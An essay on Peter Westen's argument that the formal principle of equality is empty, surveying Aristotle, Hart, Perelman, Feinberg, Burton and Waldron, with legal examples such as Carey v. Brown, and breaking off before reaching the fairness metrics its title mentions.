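# Westen's argument that equality is an empty idea, and what it means for fairness metrics

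## The principle that like cases should be treated alike

"Treat like cases alike" is among the oldest and least disputed maxims about justice in Western thought. Its less quoted second half is that different cases call for different treatment. Lawyers rely on the maxim when they argue from precedent, and so do taxpayers who complain that a neighbour with the same income paid less. Philosophers call the maxim by itself the formal principle of equality, because it requires the same treatment for like cases without specifying which cases are alike or how to treat them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines equal things as corresponding in at least one feature and differing in others, which distinguishes equality from identity.

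In 1982 the American law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the principle that like cases should be treated alike has no content. To apply it, he reasoned, people need a separate value that determines which people and which treatments are alike, and once they have that value they no longer need the principle. He concluded that lawyers and philosophers should give up the rhetoric of equality. Many of his readers disagreed, and the question now arises outside law too, wherever someone defines fairness as an equality. Computer scientists do this when they use a fairness metric, a statistical condition that requires some quantity, such as the rate of false alarms, to be equal or nearly equal for different groups of people.

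### Aristotle's formula

Writers usually trace the maxim to Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle holds there that the just is the equal, which he thinks everyone accepts even without argument. He also holds that quarrels begin when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. These claims conflict if equality means identical portions, because the second implies that identical portions are sometimes unjust.

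Aristotle's solution is proportion. A just distribution involves at least four terms, two persons and two shares. If A and B are the two people's merits and C and D are their shares, the distribution is just when A/B = C/D. Suppose the first person has twice the merit of the second and there are thirty coins to divide. The first should get twenty and the second ten. Giving each fifteen would wrong the first, although the portions would be equal. When a distribution is just, it also follows that (A + C)/(B + D) = A/B, which in the example is 22/11 = 2/1. Adding merit to coins makes no literal sense, but the algebra expresses the idea that just shares leave the ratio between two people unchanged.

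The formula needs a measure of merit. Aristotle says everyone agrees that shares should follow merit in some sense, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence. They can all apply the same formula and reach different distributions.

Aristotle based his own view of who was right on the purpose of the city, not on the arithmetic. In his political writings he grants that if people had formed the city only to make money, the oligarchs would have a good case, since a partner who put one mina into a fund of a hundred should not draw as much as the partner who put in ninety-nine. But he thinks the city exists for the sake of a good life, so those who contribute most to that have the larger claim. He reasons the same way about flutes, where the best one should go to the best player rather than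 the best born, because good birth does not improve the playing.

Aristotle may not have held the modern maxim at all. In *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, the philosopher Thomsen agrees with the law professor Christopher Peters that the passage usually cited for it is about matching goods to desert. The text gives this reading some support. Someone who thought merit irrelevant to how a society should distribute goods would have to reject Aristotle's account of distribution, but could still accept "treat like cases alike."

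### The problem of relevant respects

Any two people are alike in some respects and unlike in others. Suppose two forty-year-old burglars each broke into an occupied house at night. One has earlier convictions, the other has three children, and they have different shoe sizes. A judge who knows only that like cases should be treated alike cannot tell whether the two should serve the same term. She also needs a rule for deciding which features are relevant, and the principle does not include one.

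In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) illustrated the point with the punishment of murderers. It would be unjust to punish red-haired murderers differently from others, and equally unjust to treat sane and insane murderers alike. Red hair and insanity are both differences between people, and only a view about what makes someone responsible for a killing can explain why a court should ignore the first and consider the second.

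A similar problem arises in deciding whether people have been treated alike. Thomsen imagines a court that gives people with a certain property, P, prison terms 25 per cent longer than everyone else's. This is not inequality before the law if P is premeditation and premeditation merits the longer term, but it clearly is if P is having particular parents. He then imagines a court that gives everyone the same prison term. If P is premeditation, those identical sentences are wrong. An observer who compared the lengths of the sentences without knowing what P was could not tell which court treated people equally.

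Outside the courtroom, there are even more kinds of treatment to choose from. Maimon Schwarzschild points out in *Constitutional Law and Equality* that different kinds of equality often exclude one another. An equal opportunity to distinguish oneself allows people to become unequal. People with different needs are likely to be unequally well off if they have equal possessions, so making them equally well off may require giving them unequal possessions.

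According to Hart, the test of relevance depends on what one is judging. When the question is whether officials have applied a law justly, the law itself supplies the test. They apply the law against murder justly if they apply it to all those, and only those, who did what it forbids. Hart accepts that officials may therefore justly administer an unjust law, such as one that keeps black people out of public parks, if they enforce it only against people who broke it and only after a fair trial. When the question is whether the law itself is just, the law cannot supply the test, but Hart thinks its purpose sometimes can. If a law exists to relieve poverty, few would dispute that the relevant feature of each claimant is need. In other cases, the test varies with the moral outlook of the person or society that applies it.

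Purpose is a less secure basis than this example suggests, because people can describe a law's purpose in more than one way. Schwarzschild discusses the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. If the government's aim was to detain disloyal people, the policy detained far too many, since the overwhelming majority of Japanese Americans were loyal. It also missed obvious candidates, such as members of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. But suppose someone describes the aim as detaining people with family roots in a country that had attacked American territory. The Bund's members then fall outside that aim, and the policy no longer looks too narrow. Rejecting the second description requires arguing that ancestry is a bad reason for locking people up, and that argument does not depend on the maxim about like cases.

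### Perelman, Kelsen and Hart

Before Westen, the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman had pointed out that the formula needs standards from outside it. He did so in a 1945 essay, published in English in 1963 in *The Idea of Justice and the Problem of Argument*. Perelman listed six common and conflicting conceptions of justice, which would give to each person the same thing, or give to each according to merits, works, needs, rank or legal entitlement. He did not try to choose among them, but looked for what they share. He found that the defenders of each want the same treatment for people who have the same amount of whatever they think matters. Perelman called that feature the essential characteristic, and people who share it an essential category. Formal justice is then the principle that members of one essential category should receive the same treatment. He added that this definition does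 not settle who belongs to a category or what its members should get.

On his analysis, even "to each the same thing", which seems to have content of its own, leaves open who counts as "each". Sparta followed this rule among its aristocrats and never thought of extending it to the rest of the population.

Perelman gives the example of a society that values people by their height. Its rules follow consistently from that value and its officials apply them without favouritism, so it meets every demand of formal justice. In 1945 he concluded that the choice of a basic value is arbitrary and that people cannot reason about it. In *Justice and Justification* (1965), he still held that neither logic nor experience can prove such a value, but he now thought people could discuss it rationally, because they do criticise and justify values with reasons. This correction matters for Westen's argument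 too, because the formula's inability to supply a standard is not evidence that all standards are equally good.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen criticized a narrower ideal, equality before the law. In a passage that Thomsen quotes from *What Is Justice?* (1953 in the original German), Kelsen wrote that this ideal means only that courts should make no distinctions which the law they apply does not make. He thought it had hardly anything to do with equality, since it required courts to apply the law as it stands, whether the legal order was just or unjust. This comes close to what Hart would say about the park, except that Hart still called the impartial enforcement of a bad law a kind of justice. Thomsen's list of related criticisms also includes the Danish jurist Alf Ross in 1953 and Kenneth Winston in 1974.

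Hart considered "treat like cases alike" a central element in the idea of justice, but "by itself incomplete" and "an empty form" until someone establishes which likenesses are relevant. He compared justice with words such as "tall" and "warm", whose meaning stays the same while the standard for applying them varies with the thing described. A tall child, for example, may be no taller than a short man. The comparison shows how far Hart was from Westen, since no one proposes to drop the word "tall" just because it needs a standard from elsewhere. Westen went further than calling the formula incomplete and claimed that it becomes redundant once the relevant likenesses are established.

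### Comparative and noncomparative claims

Claims about justice can also be comparative or noncomparative, a distinction the American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). A comparative claim is a claim to treatment that depends on how others fare, whereas a judge can settle a noncomparative claim without knowing how anyone else fares.

A complaint about the weight of a vote is a simple example of a comparative claim. If a constituency of 100,000 voters elects one member of parliament and a neighbouring constituency of 10,000 also elects one, a voter in the larger constituency can complain that her vote counts for a tenth as much as her neighbour's. Without the smaller constituency she would have no complaint, because 100,000 voters per seat is neither too many nor too few in itself.

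Freedom from torture is noncomparative, because we can decide whether jailers tortured a prisoner without knowing what they did to the others. If they tortured everyone in the prison, each prisoner's complaint would be just as strong. Westen uses this example himself, as Steven Burton reports in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982). Burton objects that the US Supreme Court relied on comparison in 1879, when it explained "punishments of torture" by pointing to the punishments of seventeenth-century England and others of the same cruelty. This objection seems weak to me, at least against the example.

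The Court compared kinds of punishment to determine what a word meant, and a prisoner's claim under that meaning still does not depend on how other prisoners are treated.

People use "unjust" for both wrongful and unequal treatment, but more readily for unequal treatment. Hart remarks that a father who is cruel to his child does something wicked, but that it would be strange to call him unjust. The word fits if he punishes one of his children more harshly than the others for the same fault. But Hart also holds that a legal system would be unjust if nobody could recover damages for wanton physical harm, even though it would treat everyone alike.

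Feinberg held that in some contexts a noncomparative principle determines which similarities and differences matter for a comparative one. If each of the two burglars deserves two years in prison, a judge who gives each what he deserves will also give them equal sentences, without having to compare them. The voter's case does not work this way, because there is no weight her vote ought to have apart from the weight of other votes. Cases like hers are therefore more promising for defenders of equality than cases like the burglars'.

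### The legal setting and the course of the debate

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted after the Civil War, forbids any state to deny a person "the equal protection of the laws". Almost every law sorts people into classes, so courts read the clause as requiring states to treat people alike only if they are alike. Lawyers cared about Westen's argument because, as William Cohen put it in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, it implied that judges must at least sometimes bring in constitutional values from outside the idea of equality.

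The main exchanges ran as follows:

- 1982: Westen published "The Empty Idea of Equality" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Burton replied the same year in the *Yale Law Journal* that Westen's method would make legal rules empty as well.
- 1983: Two replies appeared in the *Michigan Law Review*. Erwin Chemerinsky, in *In Defense of Equality*, argued that Westen had proved only that equality is insufficient by itself, and Anthony D'Amato, in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, offered a single hypothetical case as a counterexample. Kent Greenawalt replied in the *Columbia Law Review*.
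- 1990: Westen expanded his analysis into a book, *Speaking of Equality*.
- 1991: The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Substance of Equality*, reviewed the book in the *Michigan Law Review*.
- 1997: Peters opened a second round with "Equality Revisited" in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Greenawalt answered him there.

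## Westen's argument that the principle is a tautology

Much of Westen's argument rests on how he defines equality and rights early in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He defines equality as the principle that likes should be treated alike and unlikes unalike. This includes every claim that someone should get a certain treatment because she is equal to, the same as or similar to another person who gets it. He defines a right as any claim that a person or group can justifiably make to some condition or power, except the claim that likes should be treated alike. Rights in this sense can come from law, morality or custom, and they can be comparative or noncomparative.

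He then argues that claims of equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler claims of right. He argues separately that restating a right as an equality causes confusion.

Other theorists had divided equality into several kinds. Perelman listed six conceptions of justice, and the political scientist Douglas Rae counted at least 108 kinds of equality. Westen replies that these are all the same formal principle with different standards filled in. He thinks a finite list is a mistake because there are as many kinds of equality as standards for calling people equal.

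### The argument step by step

The principle seems to pass from a fact, that two people are alike, to a conclusion about how others ought to treat them. Philosophers commonly hold that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Westen therefore asks what "alike" must mean if the principle is to be true. His argument runs as follows:

1. The principle has two parts: a finding that certain people are alike, and a judgment that they should be treated alike.
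2. "Alike" cannot mean alike in every respect. Only ideal objects such as numbers and geometrical figures are alike in that way, and morality does not apply to them. On this reading the principle would cover no one.
3. "Alike" cannot mean alike in some respect or other. All people, and indeed all things, have something in common, so the principle would absurdly require the same treatment for everyone and everything.
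4. "Alike" must therefore mean morally alike in a certain respect. Nature does not sort people into such classes. People create them by adopting a standard that prescribes some treatment for everyone with a given feature, and two people are alike if that standard prescribes the same treatment for both.
5. "Treated alike" needs a standard too, because treatments also resemble one another in some ways and differ in others. The natural standard is the one that made the people alike. To treat them alike is to give each of them what it prescribes.
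6. Putting these two meanings into the principle gives the result that people who "by a rule should be treated alike" are people who "should by the rule be treated alike".
7. This is circular and holds for any rule whatever. It cannot help anyone choose a rule, and after someone has chosen one, it only repeats what the rule already requires.

If the rule is two years in prison for burglary, saying that the two burglars are alike means that each should get two years, and treating them alike means giving each of them two years. The principle then becomes "people who should get two years should get two years", which is true but no use to a judge.

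The fourth step also removes the gap between facts and norms, because a person who calls the burglars alike has already accepted a norm about burglary. The conclusion about how the burglars ought to be treated follows from that norm.

Westen thinks the argument explains why the maxim has lasted 2,500 years without serious opposition, since people do not dispute a tautology. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed in 1962 that when people reduce a claim of equality to what they can defend, it soon becomes too weak to be interesting.

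Westen adds that the principle that unlikes should be treated differently follows logically from the principle that likes should be treated alike. This holds only for rules that cover everyone with a feature and nobody else. For example, a rule that an employer must pay a bonus to everyone with ten years' service does not require the employer to withhold it from newcomers.

### Equal pay for A, B and C

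Suppose a firm has three employees, A, B and C. A and B work 40 hours a week and C works 30. B and C have ten years' service and A has five. A and C are in the higher of two skill grades and B is in the lower. A is 28, B is 41 and C is 55. Their employer wants to treat like employees alike and is considering five ways to set their weekly pay.

| Pay rule | A | B | C | Who counts as equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
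| $20 for each hour | $800 | $800 | $600 | A and B |
| $500, plus $30 for each year of service | $650 | $800 | $800 | B and C |
| $800 for the higher skill grade, $600 for the lower | $800 | $600 | $800 | A and C |
| $15 for each year of age | $420 | $615 | $825 | no one |
| $700 for each employee | $700 | $700 | $700 | A, B and C |

The employer can adopt any of these rules and keep her resolution. If she pays by the hour, C may complain of earning $200 less than B, although they joined the firm in the same year. The employer can answer that B works ten hours more. C assumes that pay should depend on years of service and the employer assumes that it should depend on hours, but each can describe their own rule as equal pay for equals.

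Someone who knew the pay rule and the facts about each employee could work out every wage without asking who was equal to whom, but knowing only that the employer treats likes alike would not be enough to work out any of them. The last column adds no information because it follows from the others.

Employees can be equals without sharing a visible feature. If the firm pays $20 an hour for the higher grade and $15 for the lower, B and C both earn $600, although they work different hours at different grades. They are equals only in the value the rule assigns to their work.

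The word "equal" works here like the variable x in a formula. In "pay = 20x", x can stand for any number of hours, so it doesn't specify how many. Once someone has put in 40, she can write 20 × 40 and leave out x. In the same way, "equal" can stand for equality in hours, skill or age, but someone has to supply the measure. Westen calls equality empty because it is derivative, meaning that any norm it conveys comes from somewhere else. He does not mean that the word is gibberish or that statements containing it are false.

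The comparison with x does not by itself show that people should stop using the word "equality", though. Mathematicians find x useful because it can stand for many numbers. Westen's conclusion also depends on the claim that the word "equality" misleads people.

### Descriptive and prescriptive equality

In the wage example, two employees can be equal in a factual sense because both work 40 hours. In his 1990 book, Westen called this descriptive equality and distinguished it from prescriptive equality. Descriptive equality is sameness by a measure of how people or things are, while prescriptive equality is sameness by a standard of how they ought to be treated.

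Even descriptive equality depends on a choice of measure, since two planks can be equal in length and unequal in weight. It also depends on a margin of error. Waldron gives the example of objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces, which a laboratory balance will distinguish, while a crude grocer's scale will show a pound for both. Which instrument to use depends on why someone is weighing them.

Waldron explains how the two kinds of equality combine with a proposal to let graduates' votes count double. A critic who says that voters should have equal votes is probably relying on three statements:

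- People are equal in their rationality.
- Under the proposal, their votes would have unequal weight.
- Votes ought to have weight in accordance with people's rationality.

The first two are descriptive. The third supplies the "ought" without mentioning equality. It calls for equal votes if people are equally rational and unequal votes if they are not. This supports Westen, because the equality of the votes is a by-product of applying a standard to the facts.

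However, the factual premise that citizens are equally rational depends on how finely rationality is measured. Intelligence tests would reveal large differences between adult citizens. The critic who calls citizens equally rational is using a coarse measure, which registers only whether a person can reason at all. A supporter of double votes may accept every test result and still disagree about how fine the measure should be. For this reason Waldron finds Westen's distinction between descriptive and prescriptive equality confusing. People compare things for a purpose, so a prescriptive interest already affects what they count as a descriptive equality. Waldron would prefer to say that there are facts about voters, facts about the voting system, and a norm that connects them. That version suits Westen's thesis at least as well as Waldron's, because it puts all the moral content in the connecting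 norm.

### "All humans are equal"

Even if the formal principle is empty, the statement that all humans are equal seems to have content. Westen thinks people's right to respect comes before their equality, though it may seem that they have the right because they are equals. He considers three cases where people disagree about whether a right to human respect applies: infants with severe impairments, human foetuses, and stroke patients in an irreversible coma.

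The parties disagree about who counts as human under the rule, so repeating that all humans are equal will not settle any of these disputes. Adding that likes should be treated alike does not help either, because they also disagree about whether these three are like the rest. They have to decide which feature entitles anyone to respect, and then find out whether the foetus or the patient has it. Once they have done both, they know who is entitled to respect, and calling those individuals equals adds nothing.

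Some writers had concluded that human equality is a matter of fact, and others that it has no factual basis. Westen thinks each side is half right. Statements of equality presuppose facts about people, but only facts about the "empirical traits" that we decide "ought to carry certain moral consequences".

Voting by foreign residents is another example. Someone who wants to restrict the vote to citizens can say that this treats likes alike, because all citizens may vote, and unlikes differently, because foreigners may not. An opponent can say the same of a rule that gives the vote to citizens and resident foreigners but not to foreigners who live elsewhere. Westen concludes that it is wrong to describe the first person as opposing equality and the second as defending it, because they disagree about whether citizenship matters to voting.

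This answer works well for disputes about membership. It applies less clearly to people who have invoked human equality to oppose a ranking of human beings, since their opponents often agreed that everyone being ranked was human.

### Uniform enforcement

Another way to preserve some content for the principle is to apply it after a rule exists. Hart and Perelman both thought equality then required officials to apply the rule consistently and without favour. Perelman added that equal treatment makes a legal order predictable.

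Westen answers that "apply this rule equally" means no more than "apply this rule to the cases it covers". Suppose a bylaw sets a $50 fine for anyone who parks on a certain street, and a warden lets his cousin off. The warden is wrong because the bylaw covers the cousin. A supervisor can tell this from the bylaw and where the car was parked, without checking how the warden treated other drivers. His treatment of them may be good evidence of favouritism, but it has no bearing on what the cousin owed.

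Westen extended this reasoning in his book to rules that look neutral but affect groups differently. Waldron discusses a police force with a minimum height, which excludes more women than men. Applying the minimum to every applicant treats them all equally under that rule. If the rule is a bad measure of who should join the police, applying it treats some of them unequally under the correct rule. Westen infers that people who complain of the unequal effect are saying that the height rule is unjust. They disagree with the police chief about whether police officers need to be tall, not about what equal treatment is.

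Rules that leave officials a choice are harder for Westen to account for. If a statute allows between two and four years for burglary, a judge could give one burglar two years and an exactly similar burglar four, and comply with the statute both times. Most people would think something had gone wrong, but they couldn't identify what from the terms of the statute.

In a related case, Westen imagines that Cecil Rhodes had told the trustees of his scholarships to pay college grants either to all the scholars or to none of them, as the trustees chose. Either decision would then be just, but only because Rhodes's instructions allowed it. By the same reasoning, a requirement to give similar burglars the same sentence is one more rule about sentencing. This reasoning is consistent, but it lets Westen classify any demand for uniformity, however general, as a right.

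His answer also assumes that a rule's terms determine which cases it covers. Burton denies this. He thinks lawyers applying a rule often have to ask whether a new case is more like the clear examples the rule covers or those it doesn't, and that in doing so they are already treating like cases alike.

### Comparative rights

Westen denies that equality coincides with comparative rights, which depend on how others fare. When a company goes bankrupt, a secured creditor, who lent money against the company's property, has a right to be paid before unsecured creditors. No one can tell whether the liquidator has respected this right without finding out what the others received, yet it is a right to priority rather than equality. Veterans with a preference for public jobs have a similar comparative right, and so do candidates for a post that goes to the highest scorer. Conversely, people often express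 a noncomparative right in the language of equality, as when they say that all human beings are equally entitled to basic subsistence.

Westen thinks people confuse equality with comparative rights because both involve comparisons, but the comparisons happen at different times. Calling an apple and an orange equal means they measure the same by an outside standard, such as weight or sugar content, though they may be unequal in colour or taste. Moral equality works the same way. People first apply a standard to decide how each person should be treated, and only then compare the results. With a comparative right, they must first measure how much people differ, because the standard takes that difference as its input.

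Suppose a bankrupt company has $100,000 left. It owes $80,000 to a bank whose loan is secured on all the company's assets and $60,000 to an unsecured supplier. Under a rule of priority, the bank gets $80,000 and the supplier gets $20,000. If the law instead divided the money in proportion to the debts, the bank would get about $57,000 and the supplier about $43,000. The liquidator has to compare the creditors under either rule, but people might call only the second division equal. The fact that a rule requires comparison therefore does not show that it is about equality.

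Westen's longer example is a university's preference for black applicants, which may be enough to put a particular black applicant ahead of one white competitor but not another. An admissions officer has to compare the applicants' qualifications to determine who has a right to a place, and only then can she say which applicants are "equal" with respect to admission.

Some comparative rights are entirely rights to get what other people get. The US Constitution entitles citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others. On the usual reading, a state need not provide any particular benefit, but if it gives certain benefits to its own citizens, it must also give them to visitors from other states. A visitor's claim depends entirely on what the state gives its own citizens, so this looks like a pure right to equality.

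Westen answers that every rule prescribes the same treatment for people who are the same by its criterion, so identical treatment is not a special feature of these rights. He adds that a rule can prescribe identical amounts without being comparative. The Social Security Act, for instance, entitled surviving spouses to $255 for burial costs, and a widow could tell whether she had received the right amount without knowing what the others received.

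His last answer is that people can describe opposite rules in the language of equality. A rule that forbids a state from showing black people less respect than white people treats the two groups as equals in their claim to respect. A rule that lets the state do so also treats them as equals, in that it leaves both to the state's discretion without constitutional protection. He concludes that neither rule has a special connection to equality.

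The example shows that the vocabulary is flexible, but not that both descriptions are equally natural. Few people would call the second rule egalitarian. In ordinary speech, a right to whatever others receive is a right to equal treatment. Westen can avoid saying so because his definition counts every substantive claim, including this one, as a right.

### Justice and equality

Westen agrees with Aristotle that the just is the equal, whereas many later writers have thought that a decision can be just without being equal, or the reverse. He starts from the idea that justice means giving people their due, which he takes to mean treating them as the correct rules require. This means giving the prescribed treatment to those who meet a rule's criterion and withholding it from those who do not, which is the same as treating likes alike and unlikes differently. The steps also work in reverse, so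 "give people their due" and "treat likes alike and unlikes differently" reduce to each other, and neither specifies what anyone is due.

Westen considers a statute that sets three years in prison for armed robbery. Observers might call it just but unequal for a court to parole one robber because of an unusual physical hardship, and equal but unjust to sentence every robber to four years. In his view, both descriptions rely on one standard for justice and another for equality. If the law makes no exception for hardship, the parole is legally neither just nor equal. If the law does make an exception, that robber is not like the others, and his parole is both just and equal. None of the robbers sentenced to four years gets what the statute prescribes, so by Westen's definition the court has not treated them as equals either.

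Westen applies this argument to the motto on the US Supreme Court building, "Equal justice under law", and asks whether it would lose anything if either "Equal" or "justice" were removed.

### A case about picketing

Westen also uses judgments to show that the language of equality is redundant. In *Carey v. Brown* (1980), protesters had picketed peacefully outside the Chicago mayor's home over his policy on school busing. Illinois prohibited picketing at people's homes, except for peaceful picketing of a place of work involved in a labour dispute. The Supreme Court held that Illinois had denied the protesters the equal protection of the laws by treating them differently from labour pickets.

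Westen breaks the Court's reasoning into seven stages. In the first, the Court notes that the statute distinguishes one group of pickets from another. In the last, it declares that Illinois has treated people differently who are alike under the Constitution. The other five concern freedom of speech. The First Amendment protects peaceful political picketing on a public pavement, so the state needs a weighty reason to restrict it. Illinois could not appeal to a preference for speech about labour, because political speech is worth at least as much under the First Amendment. It also could not appeal to the privacy of the home, because it allowed labour pickets to disturb that privacy. The Court found no other adequate reason. Westen infers that the Court could have left out the first and last stages and struck down the statute for violating free speech. Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with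 the result, said much the same in his separate opinion.

The privacy argument in the case is awkward for Westen because it relies on how Illinois treated other people. The Court never decided whether the protesters had a right to picket homes, or only a right to picket them if labour pickets could. If they had only the second right, Illinois might have fixed the problem by banning both kinds of picketing. Westen replies that either right would get its content from the First Amendment. The value of political speech makes labour pickets a relevant comparison, while schoolchildren waiting for a bus on the same pavement would not be one.

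### What rests on logic and what on definition

The steps that exclude "alike in every respect" and "alike in some respect" are hard to dispute because they rest on obvious facts about people. The next step, in which "alike" comes to mean "entitled to the same treatment under some standard", is easier to dispute. One could also say that people are morally alike when they share a morally important feature, whether or not it entitles them to anything.

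Gillespie argued in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1975 that the principle is not a universal truth and applies only when there is already a duty towards the people concerned. For example, a passer-by who owes nothing to two equally needy beggars might give a coin to only one of them. If being equally needy makes them morally alike, she has treated likes differently and arguably done nothing wrong. If the principle has such exceptions, it can be false, so it is not a tautology.

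Westen objects that Gillespie has to bring in the duty from outside to explain when the principle applies. He recommends building the entitlement into the meaning of "alike" instead. This makes the principle true without exception, but only because it could not be false under that meaning. He also rejects an interpretation of "treated alike" that includes denying everyone a benefit, because the principle would then allow people to do what they know to be wrong. These are reasons to prefer his definitions, but they do not show that the words can have no other meaning.

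Westen's definition of rights has a similar effect. "Every vote shall have the same weight" is a substantive rule, and sameness is part of what it demands. Westen calls it a right, because someone had to decide that votes should weigh the same. A critic who calls it a principle of equality will say that equality has content after all. They agree on what the rule requires and that it needs a justification, but disagree about what to call it.

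Given Westen's definitions, the substitution is valid and the result is circular, so it cannot favour one pay rule or voting system over another. A counterexample will not refute the argument, because Westen can count any rule with content as a right. In *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, his reply to Chemerinsky and D'Amato, Westen (1983) accepted that the argument depends on meaning, and argued that "the emptiness of equality inheres in its very meaning". To resist his conclusion, critics therefore have to show that people who appeal to equality mean more by it than he allows.

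## Why Westen would drop the word equality but keep rights

Proving that equality is empty does not prove that people should stop using the word, because many formal concepts are useful. Westen acknowledged this in a footnote to his 1982 article, using rights as his example. He cited the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who argued that the word "right" refers to nothing in the world but helps lawyers to present the law. Suppose a legal system has ten ways of becoming the owner of a house, such as buying or inheriting it, and five consequences of ownership, such as being able to sell it. Lawyers would need fifty rules to link every way with every consequence, but the concept of ownership reduces the number to fifteen.

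Westen thinks that equality offers no comparable benefit and does harm besides. His full argument is a syllogism:

1. People should give up a concept if it is empty and also confuses them.
2. Equality is empty.
3. Equality confuses people.
4. People should therefore give it up.

Westen concluded only that people should not give equality as the reason for a decision. In a phrase that Burton quotes, he wanted it "banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

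Westen noticed that his argument looks paradoxical. If every claim of equality is just a claim of right in other words, translating one into the other should change nothing. If the translation improves decisions, equality must have had some content. He answers that the two vocabularies have the same content, but people make mistakes with equality because they do not realise it is derivative. Similarly, XLVII times XIX is the same calculation as 47 times 19, but most people will make more mistakes with the Roman numerals.

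The third premise is therefore a different kind of claim from the second. Westen could show that equality is empty by analysing what words mean, but whether it confuses people, and does so more than the alternatives, depends on how people reason.

### Hanging the Governor

Burton, a law professor at the University of Iowa, applied Westen's method to legal rules and argued that they fail the same test. He did not try to show that equality has content.

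Westen imagined two statutes, one making it a crime to hang the Governor in effigy and the other making it a crime to hang any person, including the Governor. Any lawyer would agree that the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", invalidates the first statute and leaves the second alone. But the amendment's wording does not produce this result. A literal reading would not protect someone who hangs an effigy without saying a word. Reading "speech" to mean expression would seem to protect an assassin who is expressing a political opinion.

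Westen had described the judge's task as setting the state's general duty beside its treatment of a particular person, to see whether they agree. Burton thinks this treats legal reasoning as a deduction, with the rule as one premise and the facts as the other. In his view a lawyer must make five choices to complete the deduction:

1. She chooses the rule. The First Amendment and the state's criminal law point in different directions, and no text determines which one should be the premise.
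2. She interprets the rule. "Speech" could mean talking, political expression or any expression. Justice Hugo Black, for example, seemed to insist that it meant using words.
3. She describes the facts. The state has convicted either a citizen who protested against the Governor's policies or a person who killed someone.
4. She interprets her own description. Both hangings are in some respects political expression and in some respects harmful to the Governor, so she has to decide what the words she has chosen mean here.
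5. She puts the rule and the facts together. Deduction covers only this step, and the earlier choices have already settled the result.

According to Burton, lawyers make these choices by comparing cases. They begin with a clear case of protected speech, such as a lecture criticising the Governor, and a clear case of murder, such as a man hanging his wife. Hanging the Governor in effigy is more like the lecture, and hanging the Governor himself is more like hanging the wife. Lawyers apply the formal principle when they make these comparisons, and courts rely on it when they follow precedent, so Burton holds that equality, analogy and precedent "stand or fall together".

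Westen considers whether a more precise rule would remove the need for comparison. Under one judicial test, a statute may restrict speech if the restriction is necessary to protect a compelling state interest. But an interest is compelling if it is important enough to outweigh free speech, so the test means that speech prevails unless something more important does, which is as circular as his version of equality.

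Looking for the intention behind the amendment has a similar problem. Its framers may have been thinking of John Peter Zenger, a printer whom the colonial authorities in New York prosecuted for publishing attacks on the governor. A lawyer could conclude from his case that the amendment protects only newspapers, or that it protects all thought and action, and she would need a further rule to choose between these readings. The regress of rules ends when she judges that hanging an effigy, unlike hanging a governor, is similar to what Zenger did.

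Even rules about formalities can need interpretation. If a statute requires two people to witness a will, a will with three witnesses is probably valid, because a third only makes it more certain that the testator acted freely. A law may require a signature on a contract without settling whether initials, a company seal or a computer printout of a secret number counts.

Burton compares Westen with the logical positivists, early twentieth-century philosophers who dismissed moral statements as meaningless because they were neither true by definition nor testable by observation. He thinks Westen applied a similar test to equality but not to rules. Applying it consistently would mean giving up both equality and rules, and lawyers would have nothing left to reason with. Burton concludes that the test is wrong and that lawyers should keep both.

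### Does the rule come before the comparison?

Westen agreed that rights are empty but answered that they are useful. "Give people their rights" does not specify what those rights are, just as "treat likes alike" does not specify which people are alike. Burton's demonstration that rights are empty therefore does not refute the syllogism, because under its first premise we should drop only concepts that are both empty and confusing.

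Westen also argued that a comparison can't replace a rule, because no one can call two acts legally similar before choosing a rule to compare them by. Hanging an effigy of the Governor is like giving a lecture about him in that both convey an opinion, and like a murder by hanging in that both use a rope. A judge who groups it with the lecture has already decided that conveying an opinion matters and using a rope does not.

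Burton's account supports Westen here. He writes that people sort the four cases using values that underlie the First Amendment and lie outside the rule. People group the effigy with the lecture because of those values, without which the maxim would equally allow grouping it with the murder. Burton also concedes that moving from rules to analogies does not solve the problem Westen identified.

Burton is more convincing about rules, because the two hangings show that a rule's terms often do not determine which cases it covers. But Westen can give up the assumption that they do and keep his thesis, which requires only that some standard, however vague, justify calling two cases alike. Lawyers may notice the likeness before they can put the standard into words. A judge may be sure that the effigy belongs with the lecture, write a rule to explain why, and revise the rule when the next case arrives.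 Edward Levi, whom Burton follows, described the development of law through cases in roughly this way. His account describes well how people find standards, but Westen's argument is about what justifies a conclusion once they have reached it.

Precedent is a harder case for Westen. Suppose a court once acquitted a protester who had burned a flag, and a judge who thinks that decision was a mistake is now trying a second protester, who burned a military uniform. Her own view of free speech gives her no reason to acquit him. The only reason to do so is that an earlier court acquitted someone like him. Westen could reply that following precedent is one more rule, justified by predictability. But under that rule the judge must treat this defendant as the court treated the last one, so he is at least claiming the same treatment as someone else.

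Burton raises a different objection in a footnote, and it may be his best. He objects that Westen gave no empirical grounds for thinking that equality confuses people more than rules do. People also overlook that statements of rights are incomplete, and trust their apparently plain meaning too much. If the language of equality and the language of rights both mislead people, Westen needs to show that equality is worse. His evidence comes from American constitutional law.

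### Three kinds of equal protection case

American courts sort complaints under the Equal Protection Clause into three groups, and Westen takes an example from each. If a law burdens a fundamental right or classifies people by a "suspect" trait such as race, the court applies strict scrutiny and asks whether the law closely fits an important purpose. For some classifications, including those by sex, it applies an intermediate test. For all other laws, it usually asks only whether the law is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose.

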